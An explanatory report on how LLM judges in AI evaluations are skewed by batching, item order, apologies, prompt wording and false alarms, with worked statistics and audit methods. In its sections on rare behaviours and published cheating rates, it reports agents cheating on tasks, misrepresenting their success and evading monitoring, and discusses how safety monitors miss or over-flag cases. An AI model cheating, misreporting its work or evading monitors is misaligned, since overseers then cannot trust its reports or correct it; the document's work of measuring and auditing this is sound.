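Xie and Alanwar measured this by grading the same 2,000 items per task several times, regrouping them into random batches each time. They counted how many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a comment was harmful or a student's answer was correct, changed between groupings. They compared this with the effect of trivial changes, such as rewording the instructions. The ranges cover their five main models.

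| Task | Changed in new random batches | Changed by trivial edits or rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 13–16% | 4–7% |
| Short student answers | 11–22% | 4–8% |
| Star ratings of reviews | 3–4% | 1–2% |

On the first two tasks, a standard measure of how well the grades separate positive from negative items changed by only −0.033 to +0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four larger models changed 6–15% of their decisions on these tasks. Star ratings were much more stable because few of the reviews were ambiguous. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, which may behave differently.

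Batching can also make a judge more lenient or more severe overall. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches.

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested models on deciding which papers to include in a literature review. In one review, batching raised a Llama model's score from 0.37 to 0.46 on a measure that penalises missed papers more than wrong inclusions, even though it made 85 decisions worse and improved only 29.

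Safe batch sizes depend on the task. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed steady in batches of fewer than 16 news items or fewer than eight maths problems, then fell sharply as batches grew. In *BatchGEMBA* (2025), GPT-4o kept only 2% of its single-item quality when it graded translations in batches of 16, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed fairly stable.

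### The order of scores and criteria

Even when a judge grades only one answer per request, the order in which the possible scores are listed can affect the grade. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* presented five-point scales in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in each position, so an unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B tended to pick the first, and GPT-OSS-120B picked all five about equally often.

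Changing the order of the scale changed which of several answers scored highest for 15–41% of prompts. Averaging scores over a few random orders removed much of the problem. For judges that benefited from averaging, three orders improved agreement with people about two thirds as much as ten did.

The labels on the scale can also affect scores, but *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that changing the labels or the order of the scale didn't fundamentally change the overall spread of scores, except with the small Qwen3-8B. Showing the judge a reference answer with a score attached had a much larger effect.

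Many rubrics also list several criteria, such as coherence and relevance. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that the order of the criteria shifts the scores when one prompt covers them all. Grading each criterion in a separate prompt avoids this and may be more accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), grading all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings.

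### When is batch grading defensible?

Modern pricing weakens the cost argument. Many providers charge much less for text at the start of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text, a discount called prompt caching. Xie and Alanwar compare the input tokens an evaluator pays for per item, where *S* is the length of the instructions, *L* the length of an item, *k* the batch size and *c* the discounted price as a share of the full one:

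- separate requests with caching: *cS* + *L*
- a batch without caching: *S*/*k* + *L*

Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each item takes 100, and cached tokens are billed at 10% of the normal price. Grading each item in a separate request then costs the equivalent of 300 tokens per item with caching, and 2,100 without it. Grading 25 items in one request costs the equivalent of 180 tokens per item. Caching therefore gives about 94% of the saving from batching while keeping the items separate, although this calculation ignores output tokens and the cost of storing the cached text.

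Batching may also help a judge apply the same scale to every item. In Pipal and colleagues' study, several models were better at sorting tweets by topic in larger batches, perhaps because the other tweets showed the boundaries between categories. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that a larger batch was more accurate than one text per prompt in more than half of its setups. This is weak support for batching, because the study compared five batch sizes, and by chance alone one of the four larger sizes would be the most accurate four-fifths of the time.

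An evaluator can put the same scored example in every request to provide a shared scale without batching items. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses a similar method. This fixes the general level of the scores but not necessarily their order. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked 55 physics essays. Scored examples cut the average error of their combined marks from 13.4 to 3.2, but the correlation with the human ranking was still close to zero.

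Batch grading is easiest to defend when most items are clear-cut and only the average matters. An evaluator who compares two AI models should mix their answers in the same batches, in random order, so that a harshly graded batch affects both. If the two models' answers were graded in separate batches, differences in harshness could look like differences in quality.

Repeating the grading in new random batches is better than reshuffling the old ones, because reshuffling leaves the same items grouped together. When Xie and Alanwar took a majority vote over nine orders of each batch, 52–60% of the disagreement between two sets of batches remained. A vote over 15 different batches still differed from grading each item separately on 8–18% of decisions. Where the two methods differed, separate grading was not always closer to the human labels, but it gives every item the same conditions.

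Evaluators who grade items in batches can regrade a sample one item at a time and report how many decisions change. For comparison, they can also report how many change when they only reword the prompt. Borderline items, and any item whose individual grade has consequences, should each be graded in a separate request.

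## Do order artefacts change conclusions about safety behaviour?

When an LLM judge compares two answers, their order can change which model looks safer. But the main studies of safety judges report no case in which correcting for order changed a published safety ranking or a decision to release a model. Most safety scores come from grading one answer at a time, and those scores can change a lot depending on the style of the answer and the wording of the judge's instructions.

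### What safety evaluations grade

A safety evaluation measures how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, rather than how capable it is. Evaluators may count how often the model helps with a dangerous request, refuses a harmless one, deceives a user about its work or cheats on a task. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the results help the company decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of these tests.

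Simple rules are bad at identifying refusals. A program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will miss a refusal that just changes the subject, and will count an answer as a refusal if the model apologises and then helps. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used two LLM judges for this reason. They graded over 7.1 million answers, too many for people to read.

LLM judges in safety evaluations mostly grade one answer, or one record of an agent's actions, at a time. Order therefore matters mainly when the evaluator has them grade several answers in one batch or pick the safer of two.

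### Is position or an apology the larger problem?

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 LLM judges on 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. For each pair, the judges chose the safer answer or called a tie.

In the first experiment, the researchers paired each answer with a copy that differed in one superficial way, so the right verdict was a tie. Some copies began with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", followed by the full original answer. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the copy with the apology, and eight other judges clearly favoured it too. The order of the answers had little effect on most judges, probably because they detected that the answers were almost identical.

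This experiment exaggerates the practical effect of an apology. When nothing else separates two answers, even a very weak preference can decide every pair.

The second experiment was more realistic. It used answers from two different models, altered all of one model's answers and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The table shows six of the judges. A minus sign means the judge favoured the second position or rated answers lower for including the apology.

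| Judge | Shift from position (points) | Shift from an apology (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | −29 | +10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −23 | +12 |
| Llama 3 70B | +18 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | −15 | +13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −4 | +15 |
| Command R | 0 | −8 |

Position moved the win rate by an average of 12 points across the 11 judges, compared with 8 for an apology, and had the larger effect on seven of them. Repeating the same comparisons changed win rates by at most 0.6 points, so random variation can't explain shifts of this size.

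An apology is harder to correct for than position, because it stays with the answer in either order. Suppose two models are equally safe, but only one apologises before it refuses. With GPT-4o as the judge, averaging over both orders would remove a 15-point shift caused by position but could leave a 13-point shift caused by the apology.

Checking an LLM judge against human verdicts may not reveal the problem. If most of the safe answers in the check contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree with people most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to superficial changes.

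They also tried panels of judges. The best one combined Llama 3 70B, which favoured the first answer; Claude 3 Sonnet, which favoured the second by a similar amount; and Command R Plus, which apologies barely affected. This panel was much less sensitive to position and apologies than most single judges, but both still affected it. That may be partly because Command R Plus favoured the first answer by 13 points and had the deciding vote whenever the other two disagreed.

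All these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Li and colleagues' tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that position is likely to matter much less with the strongest current judges, but they give no reason to expect that apologies will also matter less.

### Style and wording when the judge sees one answer

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) studied four open models built to detect harmful answers. They took 50 harmful and 50 safe answers and had another model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person who labelled the rewritten answers agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed which answers were harmful.

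Three of the four judges missed more harmful answers when the answers were rewritten as stories. Out of 50 harmful answers, the HarmBench judge missed 6 in their original form and 18 as stories. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, and ShieldGemma's from 25 to 35. LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer harmful answers as stories, but wrongly flagged more safe answers in that form. Rewriting the answers as bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

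With the HarmBench judge, a model that gave harmful answers 20% of the time would get a reported rate of about 35% in the original style and 24% in story form. Both figures are too high because the judge also flags safe answers. Two models that differed only in style could therefore show an 11-point gap.

The judge's instructions matter as well. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had six models each answer 400 harmful requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same answers using 12 versions of the instructions, all based on the same definition of harm. Some versions asked for a separate check of each claim, and some gave the judge the role of a safety expert. The remaining differences were only in phrasing.

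| Model graded | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Phrasing alone changed DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points between instructions with the same structure and role. DeepSeek V3 still had the highest rate under all 12 versions, but the ranking changed among models with closer rates. GLM-5 looked 7.2 points worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one version and 1.8 points better with another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded its own answers, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, warns that judges may favour answers from their own model family.

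Much of the instability came from requests involving copyright, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. The harmful rate for these requests moved by 39.6 points between versions. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, so this alone moved the overall rate by about 10 points, compared with a total movement of about 12 points averaged over the six models. The rate for chemical and biological requests moved by only 4.3 points, but that is still large next to an average rate of 5.5%.

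Zhang had no human labels for these answers, so the experiment can't show which version was most accurate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* recommends reporting the range of results over several wordings. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) similarly used several wordings, labelling each answer with three equivalent sets of instructions and adding a step to settle disagreements. This makes a label less dependent on one phrasing, but all three versions can share the same error.

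LLM judges can also be too rigid. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new information or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when that information conflicted with their existing idea of what is safe. Together with Zhang's results, this means a judge can respond to irrelevant phrasing yet ignore a relevant definition of safety.

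### Order in tests of values and preferences

Some evaluations test a model's values instead of its behaviour. Many use questions from surveys of people, so the model has to choose from a list of answers, and their order can influence its choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which argues that tests of models' cultural values are unreliable, varied this order. One question asked how important religion is in the model's life, with the answers running either from "Very important" to "Not at all important" or the other way.

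Suppose a model picks the first option 40% of the time whatever it means, and otherwise answers "Rather important". Score the answers from 1 for "Not at all important" to 4 for "Very important". The model's average is then

- 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4 with "Very important" first
- 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 with "Not at all important" first.

An evaluator who used only one order could report that the model is fairly religious or fairly secular, depending on the order. The average over both orders is 2.8, much closer to the 3.0 the model would score without its preference for the first option. This average is still slightly too low, because averaging pulls the score towards the middle of the scale, just as it pulls win rates towards 50%.

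Questions with two options have a similar problem. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome 50% of the time over both orders, and so will a model that is indifferent and picks at random. Only the second model's 50% reflects indifference, because the first model's habit of picking the first option could hide a preference between the outcomes. Looking at each order separately distinguishes the two models, since the first chooses a given outcome 100% of the time in one order and never in the other.

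Other features of the question can have large effects too. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) placed 12 models on a well-known map of cultural values that locates countries by their survey answers. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, variation caused by the test itself was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt could move a model as far as the distance between some countries.

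The models still clustered near Western positions that stress self-expression, as in earlier research. A pattern this broad can show up despite a lot of measurement error, but a claim that one model's values are closer to Sweden's and another's to Canada's would need much more careful testing.

### Why rare behaviours are fragile

Errors that barely change the score for common behaviour can make up most of the score for rare behaviour. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, and a judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 3% of the clean runs. Out of 10,000 runs, the judge flags all 100 with cheating and 297 of the 9,900 clean runs. The reported rate is 3.97%, almost four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flagged runs are clean.

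In general, the reported rate is

*r* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Here *p* is the true rate, *m* is the share of bad cases the judge misses, and *f* is the share of clean cases it wrongly flags. When *p* is small, nearly all cases are clean, so *f* largely determines the result.

The next table applies the formula to real LLM judges. For the four open judges, it uses the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured on answers in their original style. The first row comes from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Fable 5 checked its own conversations for misuse.

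| Judge | Clean cases flagged | Bad cases missed | Reported rate if the true rate is 1% | Reported rate if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, checking itself | 1% | 22% | 1.8% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 10.4% | 22% |
| LLaMA Guard | 12% | 4% | 12.8% | 37% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12.9% | 38% |
| HarmBench judge | 22% | 12% | 22.7% | 42% |

The open judges would probably do better on everyday conversations. Their false alarms come from only 50 safe answers, most of them replies to requests for something harmful. The figures for Claude Fable 5 also need care, because the researchers compared it with a stronger classifier rather than with people.

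False alarms do not necessarily change a ranking. If a second agent cheats in 2% of runs, the judge in the first example would flag 4.94% of its runs. The gap between the agents is still about one percentage point, but the second appears to cheat only about a quarter more often than the first, when it actually cheats twice as often.

The ranking can change if the judge makes more errors with one agent than with the other. Suppose it wrongly flags 3% of the first agent's clean runs but only 1% of the second's. The reported rates are 3.97% and 2.98%, so the first agent looks worse even though it cheats half as often. The error rates could differ because of the agents' styles, or because of order, if the evaluator graded each agent's runs in separate batches and the judge happened to be stricter in one of them.

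False alarms distort results much more when a test makes repeated attempts. Some tests collect many answers to the same harmful request and count a failure if the judge flags any of them. If the false-alarm rate is 3% and errors are independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would fail on 26% of requests after ten attempts and on 95% after a hundred. Real errors would probably inflate the failure rate less, because they are probably not independent. A judge may misread many answers to one request in the same way and none of the answers to another.

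*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this kind of inflation when it compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. Tests that drew many answers relied especially heavily on false alarms. When the researchers balanced harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. However, people had labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The result applies to doubtful answers and doesn't show how accurate safety judges are in general.

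### Correcting a rare rate

*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the first example, people would read the 397 flagged runs and find that 100 of them, or about 25%, involved cheating. Multiplying 3.97% by 25% gives the true rate of 1%. People need to read only 4% of the runs, but they can't find any cases that the judge missed.

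An evaluator could instead estimate the false-alarm rate from a separate set of clean runs and solve the formula for *p*, but the estimate would have to be precise. If the evaluator knows only that the judge wrongly flags between 2% and 4% of clean runs, a reported rate of 3.97% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to 2%. Narrowing the false-alarm rate even to that range would take about 1,100 runs known to be clean.

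Changing the judge is a weaker check but can be reassuring. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a safeguard with four judges, and the measured rate of compliance with harmful requests ranged from 1.96% to 2.82%. The choice of judge could still explain a one-point gap between two safeguards, but probably not a ten-point gap.

### Would published differences in cheating survive?

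Several groups now use LLMs to search for cheating by agents. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, built a tool that reads the logs of its own tests. The UK's AISI used a similar monitor for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. The rates are lower bounds only if the remaining false alarms are fewer than the missed cases.

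*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) reports that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions, or about 170 sessions, and evaded monitoring about as often. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of clean sessions for each behaviour, about half of the reported cases of each would be false positives.

Evaluators also need to agree on the denominator when they report percentages. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark, which found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful ones, with a new audit of 22 models, in which cheating produced 37.1% of the successful runs. Since models succeeded in 41.5% of runs, the same cheating accounts for about 15% of all runs. The new audit did find a higher rate of cheating, but comparing 37.1% with 0.3% makes the difference look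 more than twice as large as it is.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows which gaps between agents' scores are large enough to trust. Its cheating score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker's main page doesn't explain how Gray Swan decides whether an agent cheated, so the judge's error rate is unclear.

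No plausible grading error would eliminate that gap. A judge would have to flag over 60% of one model's clean runs and almost none of the other's to produce it from false alarms alone. The 10.6-point gap between two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%, is also fairly large. Rewriting answers in a new style changed the false-alarm rates of Eiras and colleagues' judges by at most 8 points, and those judges were older and weaker than today's best.

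The gaps at the top of the table are much less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% are practically the same. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and that doesn't account for grading errors. If the judge wrongly flagged three more clean runs in every hundred for Claude than for GPT-6.2 Astra, that would explain nearly all of the difference between them.

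A score as low as 0.8% puts some limit on false alarms, because a judge that often flagged clean runs would have reported a higher one. The limit is loose in a small test. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, which makes 125 runs if each of the 25 scenarios has one variant. If all 125 runs were clean, a judge with a 3% false-alarm rate would still flag at most one of them (0.8%) about 11% of the time.

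One way to avoid the problem is to design tasks in which a program can detect cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known shortcuts into the tasks of a coding benchmark and automatically records whether an agent uses them. No judge has to interpret the run, so neither style nor order can affect the verdict. But the count covers only the planted shortcuts, so an agent that finds another way to cheat may go unnoticed.

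## How can an evaluator tell an order artefact from a real difference?

An evaluator can test for an order effect directly by having a judge grade the same transcript again at a different point in the grading order, which the parole researchers could not do. Regrading gives the strongest evidence, followed by randomising the order before grading starts. An evaluator who has only a finished log must rely on weaker checks.

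### Regrading the same items

Counterbalancing puts every item in every position equally often. Four transcripts have 24 possible orders, but these four are enough:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

A Williams square for four transcripts uses four orders, so that each transcript appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. This balances the effects of position and of the preceding transcript. It doesn't account for the influence of the batch as a whole, because the same four transcripts always appear together.

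Li and Ding simulated judges picking the best of six items. When the judge resembled Claude Haiku 4.5, which treats the first item differently, it picked the best item 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more often with Williams squares than with random orders, at the same cost. When it resembled Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose grades depended little on position, Williams squares gave no improvement.

An evaluator can also test which part of the context changes decisions. Xie and Alanwar kept some items in place in a batch and reordered their neighbours, then tried replacing the neighbours or moving everything. On their two ambiguous tasks, the order of the neighbours accounted for 62–80% of the changed decisions, and the choice of neighbours alone accounted for at most 14%.

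A method that takes less compute is to grade each item once on its own and compare that grade with the batched one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* did this for lists of grading criteria. At every position in the list, batching made a small Qwen model more likely to mark a criterion as met, especially early and in the middle. The batched grades alone could not have shown this, because easier criteria might have come first.

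Like a swap test, these comparisons need a baseline from repeated runs in one fixed order. When Xie and Alanwar sent the same batches one at a time instead of together, rounding differences alone changed 0.5–2.1% of decisions.

### Randomising the order

Shuffling the items before grading requires no extra grading and breaks any link between an item's content and its position, except by chance. If scores still trend up or down with position over many fresh shuffles, the trend must come from the grading itself or from items lost after the shuffle. Reusing a single shuffle is a much weaker test because its chance imbalances affect every run.

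The evaluator should choose the seed before seeing any grades and publish it, so that nobody can pick the shuffle with the best result. The evaluator should also log each item's actual position, because software that runs items in parallel may not finish them in the planned order.

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) fixed their whole schedule before sending the first request. They divided it into 12 blocks of time and balanced the order of the answers and the grading instructions. A change in the service is then less likely to affect only one condition.

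Averaging over random orders can still mislead an evaluator who compares groups. Li and Ding define a group's quality as its average on the log-odds scale. By that measure, two proposals that each have a 73% chance of acceptance are as good as a pair with chances of 27% and 95%, but the average acceptance rate is 73% for the first pair and 61% for the second.

In Li and Ding's simulations, two groups had the same average quality, but one varied more. Comparing acceptance rates ranked the more varied group higher in 83% of simulations with 30 batches and 98% of those with 150, so more data made the mistake more consistent. This ranking is a mistake only if quality means average log-odds. For an evaluator who wants to know how many transcripts a judge flags, the plain average is the right measure.

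### Checks on a finished log

Human labels are the best check when regrading is impossible. People label a sample of early and late transcripts in a different order from the judge's, without seeing its grades. If their labels are lower for the late transcripts by as much as the judge's grades are, the transcripts themselves probably differ.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, analyse human and LLM grades in one regression, which can include properties of the items such as length. An evaluator can add position in the same way:

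log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *bJ* + *cx* + *dJx*.

Here *p* is the chance of a flag, *x* is the position, and *J* is 1 for the LLM judge and 0 for a person. The weight *a* sets the general level, *b* is the judge's overall tendency to flag more or less than people do, *c* is the trend in the human labels across positions, and *d* is the extra trend in the judge's grades.

This method can detect errors that change with position even if the original order was not random, but it needs many labels. Suppose people find 50 harmful transcripts among the early ones and 50 among the late ones, and the judge missed 10% of the early harmful transcripts and 20% of the late ones. The margin of error on that 10-point gap is about 14 points.

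Evaluators can also include items whose right verdict they already know. Usami and colleagues showed LLM judges two identical answers, for which the only right verdict is a tie. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-empty answers. But on 58 of 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it chose the answer in the same position in both orders. A judge that passes the test with identical answers can therefore still have position bias.

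An evaluator can simulate an unbiased grader to check whether the rest of the pipeline creates an order effect. The evaluator gives each item a verdict that doesn't depend on its position, then applies the same schedule, time limits, exclusions and analysis as in the real run. If the simulated grades still fall with position, as rulings did in Glöckner's simulation, the pipeline can produce a decline even when the judge is unbiased. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, such as how long each item takes.

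Li and Ding used simulation to check whether their model of an order effect was realistic. They fitted the model to each judge's grades, then predicted how verdicts would follow one another in 100 new batches. The 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed values.

A balance test compares the items' recorded features, such as length, task type or source, with their positions. It can reveal a confounder but misses any that nobody recorded. With 20 unrelated features, about one will fail at the 5% level by chance, so the size of an imbalance matters more than the number of features that pass. In the newer parole files, Meier and colleagues found only one clear imbalance, in legal representation.

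A permutation test asks whether chance could explain a slope:

1. Calculate the trend, for example the flagged rate in the first half of each batch minus the rate in the second half.
2. Shuffle the grades among the positions within each batch, which preserves differences in harshness between batches.
3. Calculate the trend again.
4. Repeat the last two steps 9,999 times.
5. Count the shuffles with a trend at least as large as the real one in either direction, add one, and divide by 10,000.

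If 19 shuffles match or exceed the real trend, the p-value is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. A p-value this small is good evidence of an order effect if the evaluator randomised the order and lost no items. With an ordinary log, such as the parole files, the evaluator can't tell from the p-value what caused the trend.

### Standard errors for related items

A statistical test can make a slope or a score look too certain if it treats related items as independent. Answers to ten questions about one passage tend to be right or wrong together, and the grades a judge gives in one conversation can all tend to be lenient.

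Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. A standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the value it estimates, and a 95% margin of error is about twice as large. The clustered version is

*SE*<sub>clustered</sub> = √[*SE*² + (1/*n*²) Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> (*s*<sub>i,c</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>j,c</sub> − *s̄*)].

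*SE* is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of items, *s*<sub>i,c</sub> is the score of item *i* in group *c*, and *s̄* is the average score. The sums cover all pairs of different items within a group. A pair adds to the standard error if both scores are above average or both are below, and reduces it if one is above and the other is below.

In Miller's tests of Anthropic models, accounting for clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

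Suppose an LLM judge flags 25% of 640 transcripts, grading 20 in each conversation. If grades within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1.7, and the margin of error rises from 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points. Clustering the standard errors by conversation accounts for this correlation, but it doesn't remove any bias in the score.

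The formula also needs many groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that clustered intervals were too narrow in small tests. Even with 100 independent items, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For related items, they recommend a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate.

For independent yes-or-no items, they recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the ordinary formula. If a judge flags none of 20 transcripts, the ordinary formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

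### An audit of 600 graded transcripts

Suppose an evaluator has an LLM judge look for misconduct in 640 transcripts, with 20 in each of 32 conversations, but the log contains only 600 grades. The flagged rate falls from 30% in the first half of the conversations to 16% in the second half. In a permutation test, fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would produce a fall this large.

The evaluator first checks the composition of the two halves.

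| Type of task | Flagged in first half | Flagged in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 78 of 200 (39%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |
| Chat | 18 of 120 (15%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| All | 96 of 320 (30%) | 45 of 280 (16%) |

The judge flagged coding tasks more often than chat tasks, and more of the coding tasks came early. If each half had contained equal numbers of both, the flag rate would have fallen from 27% to 18.5%, so the mix accounts for 5.5 points of the 14-point fall. If the fall had disappeared within each type of task, the mix would have been enough to explain it. If it had stayed at 14 points, the evaluator could have ruled out the mix as a cause, but not confounders that weren't recorded.

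The evaluator then finds the 40 missing transcripts. All were long coding tasks due in the second half, where they no longer fitted into the judge's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). The evaluator has the judge grade them separately, and it flags 22 (55%).

Adding these transcripts raises the second-half rate for coding tasks from 27% to 35%, and the fall, adjusted for the mix of tasks, shrinks to 4.5 points. The overall flagged rate rises from 23.5% to 25.5%, so leaving them out had also made the agent look slightly safer. If the judge had flagged only 11 of the 40, about the same share as for other late coding tasks, selective dropout would have explained almost none of the fall. If the transcripts had been lost, the evaluator could only have calculated bounds.

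The remaining fall has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance. To find out, the evaluator regrades all 640 transcripts twice in newly shuffled conversations, spreading the long transcripts across conversations so that everything fits. Each transcript appears once in the first half of a conversation and once in the second half, and the order of these two gradings is random.

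Suppose the judge flags 50 transcripts only when they come early and 27 only when they come late. The position effect is (50 − 27)/640, or 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Comparing each transcript with itself makes this estimate much more precise than one from the original log, although links between transcripts in the same conversation could widen the margin.

The regrading could have several results:

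| Flagged rate in the new positions | Transcripts that were late in the original log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still lower in the second half | Flagged as often as similar early ones | The judge has an order effect |
| Still lower in the second half | Flagged less often in either position | An order effect and an unrecorded difference between transcripts |
| The same in both halves | Flagged less often in either position | An unrecorded difference between transcripts |
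| The same in both halves | Flagged as often as similar early ones | Chance, or a fault that affected only the first run |

Many verdicts could change even if the rates in both halves are equal, so the evaluator should also repeat one pass exactly. If 12% of verdicts change between the two passes but only 3% change in the exact repetition, nobody should act on a single verdict.

Regrading also can't show which verdict is right. A judge that flags more transcripts early may be too strict at the start or too lenient later, and the evaluator needs human labels to tell which.

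### What do evaluation bodies and laboratories recommend?

Official guidance covers uncertainty in detail but contains little about order. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It recommends running several trials per item, checking LLM judges against human labels, reporting uncertainty and keeping the judges' logs, but gives no advice on the order of items. It also doesn't cover tests of agents or of how models tend to behave, which include many safety evaluations.

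The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on similar guidance and invited comments on a draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The following month, it published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. That paper recommends that evaluators state their statistical assumptions, and it proposes models that separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. Such models could include position, as Li and Ding's does.

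For pairwise grading, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) says evaluators must randomise the position of the answers and report that they did, including the number of randomised trials. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders and, if the verdict changes, calling a tie or asking a person.

Inspect offers optional shuffling, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered and paired errors directly from lm-evaluation-harness output.

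Anthropic has published detailed statistical advice by Miller, one of its researchers, but none of his five main recommendations concerns order. According to Xie and Alanwar, the company also recommends batching for content moderation that doesn't have to happen in real time.

### Does counterbalancing cost too much?

Full counterbalancing often requires too many grades to be practical. Putting each of the 640 transcripts in all 20 positions would take 12,800 grades, while the two-pass design in the audit takes 1,280. Using that design on a random sample of 200 transcripts would take 400. If 12% of verdicts changed, the sample would measure the position effect to within about 5 points, which is enough to detect a large slope but not a small one.

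Another simple design is to grade each batch forwards and then backwards. In a batch of 20, an item in position 3 moves to position 18, so every item has an average position of 10.5. If grades fall by the same amount at each step, averaging each item's two grades removes the slope. Averaging doesn't remove an effect that is strongest in the middle of the batch, or one that comes from sharing a batch with particular items.

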